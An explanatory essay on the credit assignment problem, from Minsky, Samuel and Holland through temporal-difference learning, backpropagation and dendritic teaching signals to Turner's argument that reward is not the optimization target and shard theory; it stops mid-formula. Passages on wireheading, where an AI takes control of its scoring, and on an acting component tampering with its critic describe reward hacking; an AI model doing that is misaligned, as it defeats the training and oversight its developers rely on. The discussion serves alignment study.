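# Credit assignment: from Minsky's 1961 problem to shard theory's account of values

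## What is the credit assignment problem, and how can a delayed reward be traced to its causes?

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action, or each part of a learner, contributed to an outcome, so that learning can change it accordingly. The term comes from early artificial intelligence research, and neuroscientists also use it for the question of how a brain identifies which connections caused a mistake. In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope applied it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They argued that what a learner comes to value depends on which of its computations get reinforced.

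Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in his 1961 paper *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He asked readers to suppose that winning a game of chess takes a million decisions, but the game gives only one result. "How can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" he wrote.

The obvious rule for a task with a million decisions is to give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky granted that this works in machines whose decisions are nearly independent, but added that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Chess shows why independence matters. If every move added a fixed amount to the chance of winning, regardless of the other moves, good moves would turn up more often in won games, and averaging over enough games would identify them. But a knight sacrifice is good only if the right moves follow it, so it has no fixed value that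 averaging could reveal.

Allen Newell, who had worked on the design of a chess program, saw the difficulty as a shortage of information. A result of win, lose or draw carries at most about 1.6 bits of information. Minsky quotes Newell as doubting that this much per game is enough "to permit any learning at all over available time scales".

Minsky's cautionary example is R. M. Friedberg's program-writing machine. It ran random 64-instruction programs on a very simple simulated computer, on tasks such as computing the AND of two bits and storing the answer. Whenever a program succeeded, the machine raised the chance that each of its instructions would appear again in the same place. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Changing one instruction at a time kept the machine close to whatever it had last tried, and most small changes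 to a broken program don't improve it. Friedberg's group later modified the system until it was only a little worse than chance, and concluded that its reinforcement mechanism could be the basis of a learning machine. Minsky disagreed. He argued that the modifications had merely made the search more random, and that single instructions were the wrong things to credit, since a program works or fails by groups of instructions such as subroutines.

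Minsky's remedies let a program succeed in smaller steps. Following Newell, he wanted the program to break its task into subgoals and, each time it reached one, to reinforce the rule that had proposed that subgoal, so that it could learn many times from a single game. He also wanted trainers to order problems by difficulty, so that the machine could solve the first with the methods it started with and each later one with simple combinations of methods it had just learned. The only alternatives he could see were to build in advanced abilities from the start or to search on the scale of organic evolution.

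A machine might also learn to reward itself. Minsky described a unit that learns which signals tend to precede the trainer's rewards, then issues its own reward whenever one appears. If still earlier signals can become rewarding in the same way, the machine can work through a long chain of subproblems without a trainer. Minsky warned that with that much autonomy, "the values of the system may drift to a non-adaptive condition".

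### Two early answers

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which Minsky admired, came closest to avoiding the problem. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. At each move it computed this score directly, then computed a second score by looking several moves ahead. For the second, it scored the positions it reached and worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best reply. The second score is usually more accurate, so the program used the sign of the difference between the two, called Delta, to adjust its weights. This let it learn at every move instead of waiting for the end of the game. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

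A scoring function can match its own look-ahead and still lead to bad play. A function that gives every position the same score matches perfectly but is useless, so something has to tie the scores to winning. Samuel did this by holding the weight on piece advantage fixed.

John Holland's bucket brigade, from the 1970s and 1980s, passes credit along a chain of if-then rules. Each rule has a strength, and it acts by posting a message that may match the conditions of other rules. Matching rules bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act. Each winner gives the strength it bid to the rules whose messages activated it. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment receive it as added strength. At first, only the last rule in a successful chain gains from the reward. On the next run it can bid more, so the rule before it gains more, and over many runs credit reaches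 the earlier rules that made the reward possible.

The weakness is that a rule gets credit for taking part in another rule's activation, whether or not it helped. If a rule posts a message that happens to match a highly rewarded rule's conditions, it receives a share of the credit even when the highly rewarded rule would have fired without it. Such parasitic rules grow stronger by taking credit from the rules that contributed to the reward.

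### Learning from the next prediction

Both programs are early cases of reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and today is usually a neural network. A *value function* is a learned prediction of the total future reward from a given situation, so "value" here doesn't mean what someone cares about. Later rewards often count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

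*Temporal credit assignment* means tracing a delayed outcome to the earlier actions that caused it. *Structural credit assignment* means tracing an outcome to the internal parts of the learner, such as the weights of a neural network, usually by backpropagation. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) covers only the temporal problem, as does the rest of this section.

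In his 1984 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton explored a learner with two parts. One part chose actions, and the other, the critic, learned to predict future reward. Andrew Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson had used a learner of this kind in 1983 to balance a pole on a moving cart. The learner received an outside signal only when it failed, because the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. The critic turned this rare signal into feedback on every move.

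The critic learns from the difference between one prediction and the next, which gives the method its name, temporal-difference learning:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the predicted future reward in the present situation, V(next) is the prediction one step later, and r is the reward received in between. A positive error means things look better than they did a moment ago, so the learner raises V(now) by a fraction of the error set by the learning rate.

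In a chain of three states, A, then B, then C, the only reward is 1, received after C. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, and all values start at 0. On the first pass, the steps from A to B and from B to C produce no error because every prediction is still 0. The step out of C produces an error of 1, so V(C) rises to 0.5. On the second pass, B leads to C, which now has a value of 0.5, so V(B) rises to 0.25.

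| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

All three values are approaching 1, but the reward doesn't affect A's value until the third pass. Temporal-difference learning is slower on this chain than waiting for the end and moving every value halfway toward the actual result, which would have brought all three values to 0.875 after three passes.

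Temporal-difference learning is useful when luck affects the outcome. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagines a board position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time. In a new game, you reach a position you have never seen, move from it into the bad one, and win anyway. A learner that judges positions only by the final result would rate the new position as good. A temporal-difference learner would rate it as bad because it led to the bad position, and this is the better judgment because the win was a fluke.

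Sutton also tested the idea on a random walk over seven positions, where the task was to predict at which end the walk would stop. A setting called λ controls how far back each error reaches. At λ = 0, an error changes only the latest prediction, and at λ = 1 the method amounts to waiting for the result. Over 100 training sets of ten walks each, waiting for the result gave the worst predictions. When the learner trained on the same walks repeatedly until its predictions stopped changing, λ = 0 was best. When it trained on each walk only once, the best setting was near 0.3, because a smaller λ carries information back along the walk more slowly.

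The method can fail in the same board game. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when it follows the new position. The learner's description of the bad position doesn't include what came before it, so the learner will underrate the new position. Training predictions on other predictions also carries a more general risk, close to the one Minsky had in mind. Sutton proved that the simplest version of the method converges, on average, on the right answers for a restricted class of problems. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee, and Pignatelli and colleagues review evidence that value estimates can diverge, and that how often they do depends on how heavily the learner relies on its own predictions.

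### Adjusting the policy directly

A value function grades situations. To act better, a program also has to change its policy, and policy gradient methods do so with an update of this form:

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable weights, α for the size of the step, R for the total reward that followed the action, and b for a baseline, which can be 0 for now. The policy gives action a the probability π(a|s) in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the rule strengthens every move of a won game, including the blunders, which looks a lot like giving each move an equal share of the credit.

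It is still right on average. The probabilities of all the actions available in a situation must add up to 1, so making one more likely makes the others less likely. When the reward doesn't depend on which action is chosen, these changes cancel out over many games. The effects of an opponent's mistakes and of good play elsewhere in the game therefore cancel out, leaving the effect of the action itself, given how the policy currently plays the rest. A knight sacrifice, for example, gains credit only to the extent that the policy tends to find the follow-up.

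The difficulty is the number of games this takes. If a result is the sum of N independent contributions of equal size, one from each decision, then the other decisions produce noise about √N times as large as the effect of any single decision. Distinguishing that effect from the noise takes on the order of N games. For Minsky's million decisions, that is on the order of a million games, even in the easy case where moves don't interact.

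Subtracting a baseline b from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. For example, a policy with a single weight might choose with equal probability between two actions, one worth 101 and the other 99. With no baseline, trying the better action moves the weight by +50.5 (in units of α) and trying the worse one moves it by −49.5. The average is +0.5, which is in the right direction, but the individual updates are large and have opposite signs. With b = 100, both trials move the weight by +0.5.

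The natural baseline is the value function's prediction for the situation. R − b then estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the action turned out than the learner expected. A critic can also estimate the return from the rest of the game, so that r + γV(next) replaces R. The policy is then updated using the temporal-difference error, and luck in later moves no longer affects the update. However, the critic's errors do affect it, and playing more games does not average them out.

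### What counts as credit

These methods mostly use closeness in time as a proxy for relevance. With γ at 0.99, the discounted sum credits an action with about 37% of a reward that arrives 100 steps later and about 0.004% of one that arrives 1,000 steps later, whether or not the action mattered. Enough experience can correct for this, but the learner needs more trials because of the delay.

A better stand-in for credit would need a precise definition of credit. Researchers agree in words that credit is an action's influence on an outcome, but a survey by Pignatelli and colleagues found that they had no agreed mathematical definition. In one small task from the survey, the first choice alone decides the result. Every later action is optimal because none can do harm, but none contributes to the outcome. Expected reward can therefore identify which actions are good enough to take, but not which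 were necessary. The survey proposes a common form for measures of credit, a function that takes a context, an action and a goal and returns a measure of influence. Nine existing measures fit this form, which makes them easier to compare but leaves open which one is credit. Measures of causal influence are reliable but very hard to learn from experience, while expected reward is easier to learn but less reliable when the environment changes.

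One of the nine comes from *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the question "given an outcome, how relevant were past decisions?" It measures relevance by dividing the probability that the learner took an action, given the outcome that followed, by the probability that the policy gave the action beforehand. Suppose a policy opens the left of two doors half the time, and 90% of the episodes that reach a treasure began with the left door. The ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which by Bayes' rule means that opening the left door makes the treasure 1.8 times as likely as it was before the choice. An action that made no difference has a ratio of 1. The method multiplies the reward by the ratio minus 1, so such an action gets nothing, however recent it was. The right door gets 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8 times the reward, even from an episode in which the learner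 never opened it.

The calculation is exact given the true hindsight probabilities. But the learner has to estimate them, and they change whenever the policy does, so much of the difficulty of assigning credit becomes the difficulty of estimating these probabilities. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed the benefits on small tasks they had designed to expose particular failures of the older methods.

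Several groups now apply hindsight to language models that act over many steps, but work from 2026 has not settled on a measure. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the outcome into the model's prompt and uses the probabilities the model then assigns to its earlier actions, instead of making a separate estimate. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes a method of this sort that rescales the scores, divides them by their average and clips the extremes, so they no longer equal the ratio in the 2019 theorem. It also describes a method that compares the actions taken whenever the same situation comes up again.

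In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) ask a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which earlier events explain an outcome, instead of using probabilities. Their procedure divides the reward among those events in proportion to the weights the model gives them. It then divides each event's share among the events that explain it, and continues back to a set limit, keeping the total reward the same. They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game with a long sequence of tools to build, and gave all the reward at the end of the episode. PPO, a standard policy gradient method, did barely better than random play. The new method did about as well as LaRe, an earlier technique that also uses a language model, in episodes of 150 steps, and scored about twice as high as LaRe in episodes of 1,000 steps.

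That is a large gain on the problem Minsky described, although some of it must come from the model's earlier training, since text about such games would suggest that the wood came before the pickaxe without a thousand episodes of play. Corcoll and colleagues wrote six versions of the prompt, with criteria for what makes an earlier event an explanation that range from simplicity to whether the outcome would be less expected without the event.

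## How do networks and brains find which parts to change, and what must a learner assume?

A program that has worked out which move won a game still has to change the policy that chose it. If the policy is a neural network, thousands or billions of weights produced that move. A weight is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. The structural problem is to find which weights to change, in which direction and by how much.

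In the late 1950s, credit assignment was easy in Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and Bernard Widrow's ADALINE because only one layer of weights could learn. Each of those weights fed directly into an output whose correct value the trainer knew, so the learning rule could change a weight in proportion to the output's error times the input arriving through that weight. *Whose Fault Is it Anyway?* describes the rule Widrow developed with Ted Hoff as an early, rough form of gradient descent, which changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

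The rule fails once there are adjustable units between the inputs and the outputs. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, called these hidden units, because the task doesn't specify what they should do. When an output is too low, a hidden unit that excites it should have been more active, and one that inhibits it should have been less active. A rule that uses only a hidden unit's own inputs and activity can't distinguish these two cases.

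Some tasks are impossible without hidden units, such as detecting whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its centre. No single input is evidence either way, so adding up the evidence from each one is useless. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network to detect this symmetry with two hidden units, after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit had equal and opposite weights from mirror-image positions, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled to zero. The weights on each side of the centre were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total that only its mirror image could cancel.

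### Passing the error backwards

One way to find each weight's effect on the error is to change it slightly and run the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million extra runs. Backpropagation finds all the effects with one forward pass and one backward pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which gives a weight's effect on the error by multiplying the effects at each step between them.

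The smallest network with a hidden unit has one input x, one hidden unit h, one output y and two weights:

h = w1·x, y = w2·h, loss L = ½(y − target)²

With x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and a target of 2, the hidden unit is 0.5, the output is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The backward pass starts at the output:

- ∂L/∂y = y − target = −1
- ∂L/∂w2 = −1 × h = −0.5
- ∂L/∂h = −1 × w2 = −2
- ∂L/∂w1 = −2 × x = −2

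The third line gives the hidden unit's error signal, which the task did not supply. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.1 times each gradient moves w1 to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05, which raises the output to 1.435 and cuts the loss to about 0.16. In a larger network, each hidden unit adds up the signals from all the units it feeds, and the procedure repeats layer by layer.

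A gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a tiny change in one weight while the others stay fixed, so it is not a full account of what caused the outcome. The gradient for w1 is four times the gradient for w2, but w1 isn't four times as responsible for the error. Setting either weight to 0 would make the output 0, and either raising w1 to 1 or raising w2 to 4 would fix the error. The gradient also doesn't hold over large changes. Raising w1 by 1 takes the output to 3, which is as wrong as before. If both weights start at 0, both gradients are 0, so neither weight changes even though the output is wrong. Each weight is useless without the other, which is a small example of Minsky's difficulty with single instructions. Starting from small random weights, as Rumelhart and his co-authors did, avoids this particular problem.

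Several people found the method before it became famous. In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) traced the underlying idea to work in the early 1960s by Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus and others. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure, with computer code, in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970. Paul Werbos developed the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis and published an application to neural networks in 1982. The 1986 paper credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. Geoffrey Hinton has since said that press reports of him inventing backpropagation are "completely wrong". He called it a rare case where "an academic feels he has got too much credit for something" (Synced, 2020).

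The 1986 paper added a demonstration of what hidden units learn. One network learned 100 of the 104 facts about who was related to whom in two family trees, one English and one Italian, and then answered the other four correctly. Its inputs had a separate unit for each person and no information about age or family, but its hidden units came to represent a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family.

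### Could a brain do the same?

Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". The two-weight example shows one reason. The signal for w1 was −1 × w2, so adjusting w1 requires the value of w2. A computer can look it up. In a brain, w1 would be the strength of a synapse where a signal enters a neuron, and w2 the strength of a synapse at the far end of that neuron's axon, its output fibre. There is no evident way for information about the second synapse's strength to reach the first. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem.

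In *The recent excitement about neural networks*, Francis Crick (1989) complained that most neural networks were "unrealistic in important respects". He observed that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to require information to travel rapidly backwards along axons from each of their output synapses. Axons do carry some material backwards, but orders of magnitude too slowly for this.

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) found in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* that the copy isn't necessary. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. In the example, a fixed number b replaces w2 in the signal for w1. If b is 1, the signal is −1 instead of −2, which is the right direction at half the size.

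If b is −1, the signal has the wrong sign, and w1 starts to fall. With small steps, the output drops from 1 to about −1.7. By then w1 is negative, which makes the hidden unit negative, so the ordinary rule for w2 lowers w2 too. Once w2 falls below zero, the forward weight has adapted to the fixed feedback weight b, and the signal to w1 has the right sign. The weights settle near −2.43 and −0.82, whose product is the target of 2.

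Larger networks behave similarly. The random signals start at about 90 degrees to the ones backpropagation would send, so they are no better than chance at first, and then move closer to them without ever matching exactly. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, feedback alignment reached an average error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation. But in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested it on harder tasks using two collections of photographs, CIFAR and ImageNet, and found it significantly worse than backpropagation.

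By 2020 they and others were defending a looser version of the idea, in which feedback changes the activity of the neurons it reaches instead of carrying a separate error signal. The difference between a neuron's activity with and without feedback serves as an approximate error. In the example, feedback from the correct answer would push h above 0.5, and the size of the push would determine how the synapse at w1 changes. This needs only information available at the neuron. Whittington reviewed several models of how neural circuits could approximate backpropagation in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, and these models learn about as efficiently as artificial networks.

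In 2024, Yuhang Song and colleagues proposed prospective configuration as a rival to backpropagation. Backpropagation changes the weights, and the network's activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, the activity first settles into the pattern the network should have produced, and the weights then change to make that pattern easier to reach. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water, but it still smells the salmon. Backpropagation reduces the response to the sight of the river, because that response led to the wrong prediction of sound, so next time the bear expects less smell as well. In prospective configuration, the response drops before any weights change, so the predicted smell falls below the actual smell. The network corrects that error too, by strengthening the connection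 that predicts smell.

A brain might also learn from a cruder signal that reaches many neurons alike, and dopamine seems to be one. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect juice after a cue. The neurons first fired when the juice arrived, but after training they fired at the cue instead, and their firing dipped if the juice didn't come when it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that a temporal-difference error would behave the same way. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals instead learn backwards from a reward, by working out which events tend to precede it more than chance would predict. When they gave mice sugar water at random times, the dopamine response to it grew with experience, although a prediction error should have stayed level or shrunk. In 2025 Lechen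 Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials, which weakened the dopamine response to the original cue unless the extra rewards had a cue of their own. A temporal-difference model that represented the time between trials could explain this, but the backward-learning model could not.

Under either account, a broadcast signal doesn't specify how much each neuron contributed, so each neuron has to estimate its own contribution. Lansdell, Prakash and Kording note in *Learning to Solve the Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) that this kind of learning becomes much slower as the number of neurons grows. In a comparison by Lillicrap and colleagues, a network that sent the same reward to every neuron learned slowly on a task where backpropagation and feedback alignment were both fast.

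### Looking for a neuron's own teaching signal

An experimenter can't recognise a teaching signal meant for one neuron without knowing what that neuron should have done, and nobody knows this in ordinary behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, therefore designed a task that set each neuron's role. They picked eight or ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other rotated it away. The mouse received sugar water when the pattern reached the target, so the team knew which neurons should become more active and which less.

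The team then measured whether signals in the neurons' upper dendrites, the branches where feedback from elsewhere in the brain is thought to arrive, were larger or smaller than expected from the activity near the cell body. When the pattern was turning towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When it was turning away, the relationship reversed. This held in all six mice. A broadcast signal would have moved both groups the same way. When the team used light to activate inhibitory cells that quieten the upper dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

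*Nature* published the study in February 2026, and MIT quoted its senior author, Mark Harnett, calling it "the first biological evidence" of such neuron-specific teaching in the cortex. It is the most direct evidence so far, but the signals were faint. A classifier using only the dendritic measure could tell whether a trial was about to succeed or fail 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. Quietening the dendrites also disrupts whatever else they do, so the loss of learning doesn't prove that learning depended on these particular signals. The signals are also not specific to backpropagation. They followed the change in the error instead of the error itself, and Francioni and colleagues consider them compatible with target propagation, which sends each layer a desired activity instead of a gradient.

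Two other experiments from 2026 are consistent with this account. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues trained mice to lick one of two spouts and then moved the spouts. Some upper dendrites became strongly active when a mouse missed and corrected itself with a second lick, but not when it missed and gave up. Most of the activity came after the correction had begun, too late to have caused it, which suggests a role in learning. The team did not test whether blocking this activity would affect learning.

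In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) rewarded mice for raising the activity of a single neuron among the 480 or so typically visible under the microscope. Within 40 trials, that neuron's response roughly doubled, while most of its neighbours changed little. By the rule of thumb for averaging out noise, finding one neuron among 480 from a single reward per trial would take hundreds of trials. The mice had more information than that, because the reward spout moved towards them whenever the neuron was active enough, but the result still shows that a brain can quickly find the right part to change.

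### Where the error comes from

Backpropagation properly distributes credit among a network's parts, as the bucket brigade tried to do, but it can start only once feedback shows which way is better. In the two-weight example, somebody supplied the target, and calculus gave the change to each weight. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, asked how a learner that acts can get such feedback at all. He defines credit assignment broadly, as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements", where a strategy can be anything with interacting parts, including a company or a set of rules.

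Demski's central claim is that prediction gets this direction "for free" and action doesn't. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast should have been higher. The outcome is the right answer whatever the forecast was. But a driver who takes the coast road and arrives in 40 minutes doesn't know whether the inland road would have taken 30 minutes or 60, and so can't tell whether to take the coast road more or less often. In a long series of choices, the driver also can't tell which turn slowed the trip.

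The usual solution is to learn a predictive model first, such as a critic, and use its predictions to train the actions. Demski calls the need for this extra step the "gradient gap". The method works only if the part that chooses actions can't adjust the critic. Otherwise, that part could make its choices look good without improving them, much as parasitic rules in the bucket brigade collected credit without contributing to the result.

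This is awkward for anyone who wants a theory of an embedded agent, one that is made of the same stuff as the rest of its world and can change itself. Ideally, such a theory would describe a single agent whose parts all serve its goal, but Demski's learner has one part that pursues accuracy and another that pursues reward, with a barrier between them. If the acting part removed the barrier, it might destroy what had allowed it to learn. Yet a complete barrier is impractical, because an agent with limited time has to let its goals influence which things it predicts.

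A sensible agent could want accurate beliefs for the same reason people use pocket calculators, which are useful without sharing their users' goals. It would then leave its predictor alone. This may make the problem seem less troubling than Demski finds it, but it doesn't explain how an agent becomes that sensible while it is still learning, which is the period Demski is worried about.

Policy gradients are a harder test of the argument, because they improve actions without predicting anything. In the earlier example of two actions worth 101 and 99, a learner that receives 101 once can't tell whether the other action would have earned 99 or 200. But a learner that faces the same choice many times will try both actions, and its average update will favour the better one. Demski accepts that this softens the argument, though the updates are much noisier and the learner is assumed to keep returning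 to the same situations. Neural networks depend somewhat less on that assumption, since they can apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones, but they would still learn nothing useful from a choice unlike any other they face.

Engineers satisfy the assumption by splitting experience into episodes, such as separate games, and treating the rewards in each as the result of the actions in it. They often run those episodes in a simulator, which Demski regards as cheating because a simulator is a very good model of the world. Schmidhuber has a design without fixed episodes, where the learner chooses when to evaluate its recent changes and undoes them if its recent average reward is below its lifetime average. Demski's counterexample is a world where every reward shrinks steadily over time, so the learner undoes every change, good or bad.

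It therefore seems that a learner can sometimes learn to act without learning to predict, but it still needs some assumption about which rewards to credit to which actions. A critic can learn much of this connection from experience, while a policy gradient relies on episodes, discounting and a great many repetitions.

Demski grants that evolution is a counterexample too. It improves behaviour without a model because each genome's reproductive success is the feedback, and rival genomes in the population provide the comparison that a single actor lacks. Engineers can imitate this if they already have a reward and can run many copies of a program. An animal can't use it to learn during its own life, because natural selection removes a bad strategy when the animals that use it die or fail to reproduce.

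## Does credit assignment determine what a learner comes to value?

Reward changes a policy, but the update rules don't specify what the policy will pursue if it becomes capable of pursuing goals. It might pursue the reward itself, or the things that came with the reward in training, such as winning games or finding food. The difference matters for alignment because an AI system that wanted reward could get it by taking control of the scoring. Researchers call this wireheading, by analogy with an animal that stimulates its own reward circuit through an electrode.

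### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't, in general, produce agents that pursue reward. One of his examples is a meal with friends. When you bite into a slice of pizza, the taste releases reward in your brain, and credit assignment makes the thoughts that led to the bite more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts were about seeing your friends, the shop being nearby and lifting the slice to your mouth. If none of them was about reward, the meal has mostly strengthened your interest in pizza and friends. Someone who went in thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" would strengthen that thought too, and might eventually come to care about reward for its own sake.

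Turner thinks the word "reward" misleads people because it suggests pleasure, so he tries replacing it with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person trains an AI by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever it puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the AI's routines for recognising trash and picking it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since its decisions come from routines about trash, and pressing the button would only train it to press the button again.

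Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward. High reward alone isn't enough, because an agent that cares only about trash would also get it. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Turner expected capable agents to value reward somewhat, as some people seem to, but to be motivated mainly by other things.

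Turner would also have designers ask which routines each reward will strengthen, instead of looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise. Designers look for such a reward when they see reward as a measure of how good an outcome is, a common view that Turner rejects.

Some theorems prove that certain reinforcement learning algorithms arrive at the best possible policy for their reward. Turner replies that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. If they did, every learner would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. A real agent leaves most actions untried, and one that tried them all would soon die.

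A simpler argument for expecting reward optimizers is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at high reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly aim at other things. This shows that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically, but it is little evidence of how often selection does produce agents that aim at what it selects for. Turner also replies that if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

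Researchers disagreed about how new this was. Evan Hubinger replied that he had already said explicitly in his 2019 work on learned optimization that nobody knew how to train an agent to optimize a chosen reward. Turner thought that many people who accepted the point still forgot it elsewhere in their reasoning. In a later retrospective, he described an alignment workshop where Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximization as the result of reinforcement learning and was incredulous when Turner disagreed.

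### Shard theory

In September 2022 Quintin Pope and Turner extended the argument to people in the essay "The shard theory of human values". David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the theory as a research programme on how the rewards an agent receives relate to the values it learns. Pope and Turner made three assumptions about the brain. Most of the cortex starts out with roughly random connections, so it has to learn nearly everything. The brain learns a model of the world by predicting its own inputs. It also learns by reinforcement, from fairly simple reward circuits that genes specify, such as one that responds to sugar.

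On this view, the genome can't make a person value juice directly, because it can't specify where in the brain the concept of juice will form, so the value has to develop through experience. A baby happens to drink some juice, the sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led to the sip, such as reaching for a pouch in front of it. Later sips strengthen other responses, such as turning round for a pouch that has gone out of sight. Meanwhile, the baby learns to predict the results of its actions and acquires a concept of juice that these responses can use. By the time it can plan, it has a collection of learned influences that favour plans it expects to end in juice. Pope and Turner call such a collection a *shard*. The influences in a shard come from similar past reinforcement and become active in similar situations.

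Shard theory describes shards as bidding on plans. A juice-shard pushes for plans that lead to juice, using whatever methods worked in the past, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind. Other shards bid too, so a baby may go back and forth between a juice pouch and an interesting adult. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of the essay, gives a social example in which a friend's smile triggers reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, and this begins to build a friendship-shard.

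Shard theory offers an explanation of why most people wouldn't choose to wirehead. The juice-shard favors plans according to how much juice they are likely to produce. Wireheading produces none, and a person who wireheads will soon stop looking for juice, so the shard weighs against it. Shards for friends or dogs would do the same. This explanation works only if people care about the things themselves more than about how the things feel. But in the first essay, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure.

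Pope and Turner also use shards to explain why altruism weakens with distance. Many people would ruin expensive clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but wouldn't send the same amount of money to save a child abroad. If the rewards that built their concern for others came mostly from people nearby, the resulting shard should be most active when someone nearby needs help. This prediction matches the behaviour, but an inherited tendency to help neighbours first would produce the same pattern.

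Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that many human values are heritable. Twin studies find that genetic differences account for part of the variation in things like political attitudes, which is surprising if values come from a general learning process and a few simple rewards. Turner answered a similar comment by saying that mathematical skill also seems to be heritable, yet the genome probably doesn't contain any mathematics. Genes could affect how fast a region of the brain learns, or how its neurons are first wired. They could also make sugar more rewarding for some babies than for others, which would give those babies stronger juice-shards. Heritability is therefore compatible with learned values, but it counts against any version of the theory in which experience alone explains why people's values differ. Shard theory still needs an account of which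 genetic differences lead to which values.

In December 2022 the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan, who sympathised with the project, split shard theory into nine claims and gave his doubts about each. He didn't know how to identify a shard in a neural network, or even in himself. He also found no account of how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines the shards' bids. (Holland's bucket brigade specified what each rule bid and which rules received that bid.) Chan also questioned the claim that designers could learn to produce the values they want by choosing the right schedule of rewards. In shard theory, an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its early experiences, and this dependence might be too chaotic to predict.

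Turner later said that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had turned to experiments instead, and counted a study of a maze-solving network as evidence that real systems develop several motives that different situations activate. He also became less attached to planning around shards, because he expected the most important AI systems to be language models with tools, and he didn't think those systems would have goals of their own.

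### What one update strengthens

The pizza story assumes that reward strengthens the thoughts behind an action. A very small policy can be used to check this. Let the probability of drinking be

p = sigmoid(Σ w·x)

Each x is 1 if a feature is active in the network and 0 if it isn't, and each w is the weight on that feature. The sigmoid function turns any total into a probability, with a total of 0 giving 0.5. If the agent drinks and receives a reward of 1, a policy gradient with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline changes each weight by

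Δw = 0.1·(1 − p)·x

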